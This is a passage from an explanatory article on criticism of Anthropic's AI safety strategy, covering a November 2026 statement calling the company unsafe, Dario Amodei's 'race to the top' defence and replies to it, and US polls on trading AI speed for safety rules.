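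The sharpest attack on Anthropic's position came on 18 November, in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's pledge to pause, which it had withdrawn in February. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) that signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 of them within a week. People can call Anthropic inconsistent whether they want AI development stopped or sped up, so the signatures are better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular policy.

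Amodei defended the company's strategy in his second essay, 12 days later. He wrote that a leading lab can pull the others towards safer habits, which he calls a race to the top. His example was that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies soon become interested in it. He admitted that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He called a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

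OpenAI's promise to take embedded evaluators, made within days of Anthropic's, is some evidence for the race to the top. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's standards are still far too low to be a good end point, and that a company can set an example without being in the lead. Amodei partly concedes the second point, saying the effect is weaker for a company that isn't leading. Nobody has tried to measure whether Anthropic's example has reduced the danger more than its competition has increased it, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

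### What do voters want?

Most Americans would accept slower AI development in return for safety, at least when a pollster puts it that way. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between two statements. Eighty per cent chose the one saying the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then develops more slowly, and 9 per cent chose the one saying it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer such rules.

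In autumn 2023, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI more capable than people. The institute was not neutral, as it had organised the 2023 letter. Five per cent of respondents favoured developing such AI quickly and without regulation. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should build it until it was proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever build it.

Both questions pair faster development with weaker rules, which makes speed sound reckless. Neither includes a definite loss from slowing down, such as a cure that arrives two years later. In the same Gallup survey, 79 per cent said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so many people evidently want both safety rules and the lead. They can have both if the slowdown is shorter than the lead, but the polls don't show which they would give up if it were longer.
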